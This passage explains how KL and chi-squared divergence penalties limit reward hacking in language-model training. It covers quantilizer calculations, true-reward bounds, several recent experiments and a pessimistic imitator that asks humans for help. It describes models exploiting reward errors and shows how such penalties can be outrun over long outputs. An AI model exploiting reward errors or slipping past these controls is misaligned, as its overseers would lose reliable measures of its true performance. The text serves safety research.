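KL divergence penalizes a model only lightly for making a rare output likely, because it averages the logarithm of the ratio between each output's new probability and its probability under the trusted model. Huang, Zhan and colleagues argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) that KL divergence is provably too weak to prevent a model from exploiting errors in the reward. They use the chi-squared divergence instead, which averages the ratio itself. Making an event of probability 10⁻⁸ certain requires an average ratio of 100 million, but a KL divergence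 of only 18.4 nats.

The table shows how likely a 10⁻⁸ event can become under different limits (own calculations). A 0.1-quantilizer satisfies all of them.

| Limit | Highest probability of the event |
|---|---|
| KL divergence of 20 nats | 100% |
| KL divergence of 2.3 nats | 15% |
| Average ratio of 10 | 0.03% |
| Ratio of 10 for every output | 0.00001% |

A stricter divergence does not solve the problem of length. For independent tokens, the average ratios multiply, so an average ratio of 1.02 per token becomes about 400 million over 1,000 tokens (own calculation). That is more than enough to make the event certain.

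Chi-squared penalties can, however, guarantee an improvement in true reward. The guarantee in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) depends on the correlation r between measured and true reward under the base policy:

true gain ≥ r·G − √(1−r²)·√(χ² − G²),

where G is the gain in measured reward, in standard deviations, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence. If r = 0.9 and the measured reward follows a normal curve, a 0.1-quantilizer gains at least 0.5 standard deviations of true reward. For a 0.01-quantilizer the bound is −1.8, so the true reward might fall (own calculations). A correlation measured on ordinary outputs supports moderate optimization but not strong optimization.

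This work builds on *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which applies the penalty to the situations a policy reaches instead of the actions it takes. In tests on several tasks with flawed rewards, this penalty led to better true performance than the usual penalty on actions, and chi-squared divergence often did better than KL.

Huang and colleagues adapted the chi-squared penalty to choosing among n answers. Their method accepts high-scoring answers with a limited probability instead of always taking the top one, so that raising n does not increase optimization against the reward model. Its guarantee does not weaken as n grows, and accuracy hardly fell in their experiments. The method still requires choosing the penalty's strength, and the best choice depends on the reward model's error, which is usually unknown.

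### Penalties in recent training experiments

Recent experiments suggest that KL penalties help in practice, even though they don't guarantee safety. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a model trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with the penalty than without it. When the reward model was trained to give low scores when in doubt, the penalty was unnecessary. In image generation, *iADD* (2026) found that a KL penalty reduced reward hacking but performed worse than the paper's own method without one.

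The total divergence also does not determine the result. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) examines a method that periodically replaces the base policy with the current model. In theory, k replacements lead to the same final policy as a penalty k times weaker. In the experiments, the measured rewards were similar, but the true reward was significantly higher with the replacements. The route training takes seems to matter, and a limit on the final divergence cannot account for it.

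*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that developers need either a good base policy or a good reward to get nearly optimal results with a divergence penalty. Loosening the penalty to make up for a poor base policy gives the model more room to exploit errors in the reward.

### Asking a human in unfamiliar cases

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the base policy instead of the penalty. Their imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the people it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. If three models give an action probabilities of 10%, 5% and zero, the imitator gives it zero. The resulting probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability that the imitator asks a human for help.

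If the set contains the correct model, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people do. Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is therefore within the same budget of the people. Such a policy can never do anything the people would never do, even in an unprecedented situation. The imitator's requests for help also become rare.

Nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating it with several separately trained models, but they are reluctant to rely on this approximation where a catastrophe could happen, because all the models might miss the same possibility. They also expect the method to limit how far a system can surpass human performance.

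Even if the trusted model imitated people perfectly, limiting divergence from it would protect only against things that people never do. If the people being imitated would cause some harm once in 100 million texts, a budget of 0.02 nats per token would allow a trained model to cause it in every 1,000-token text.
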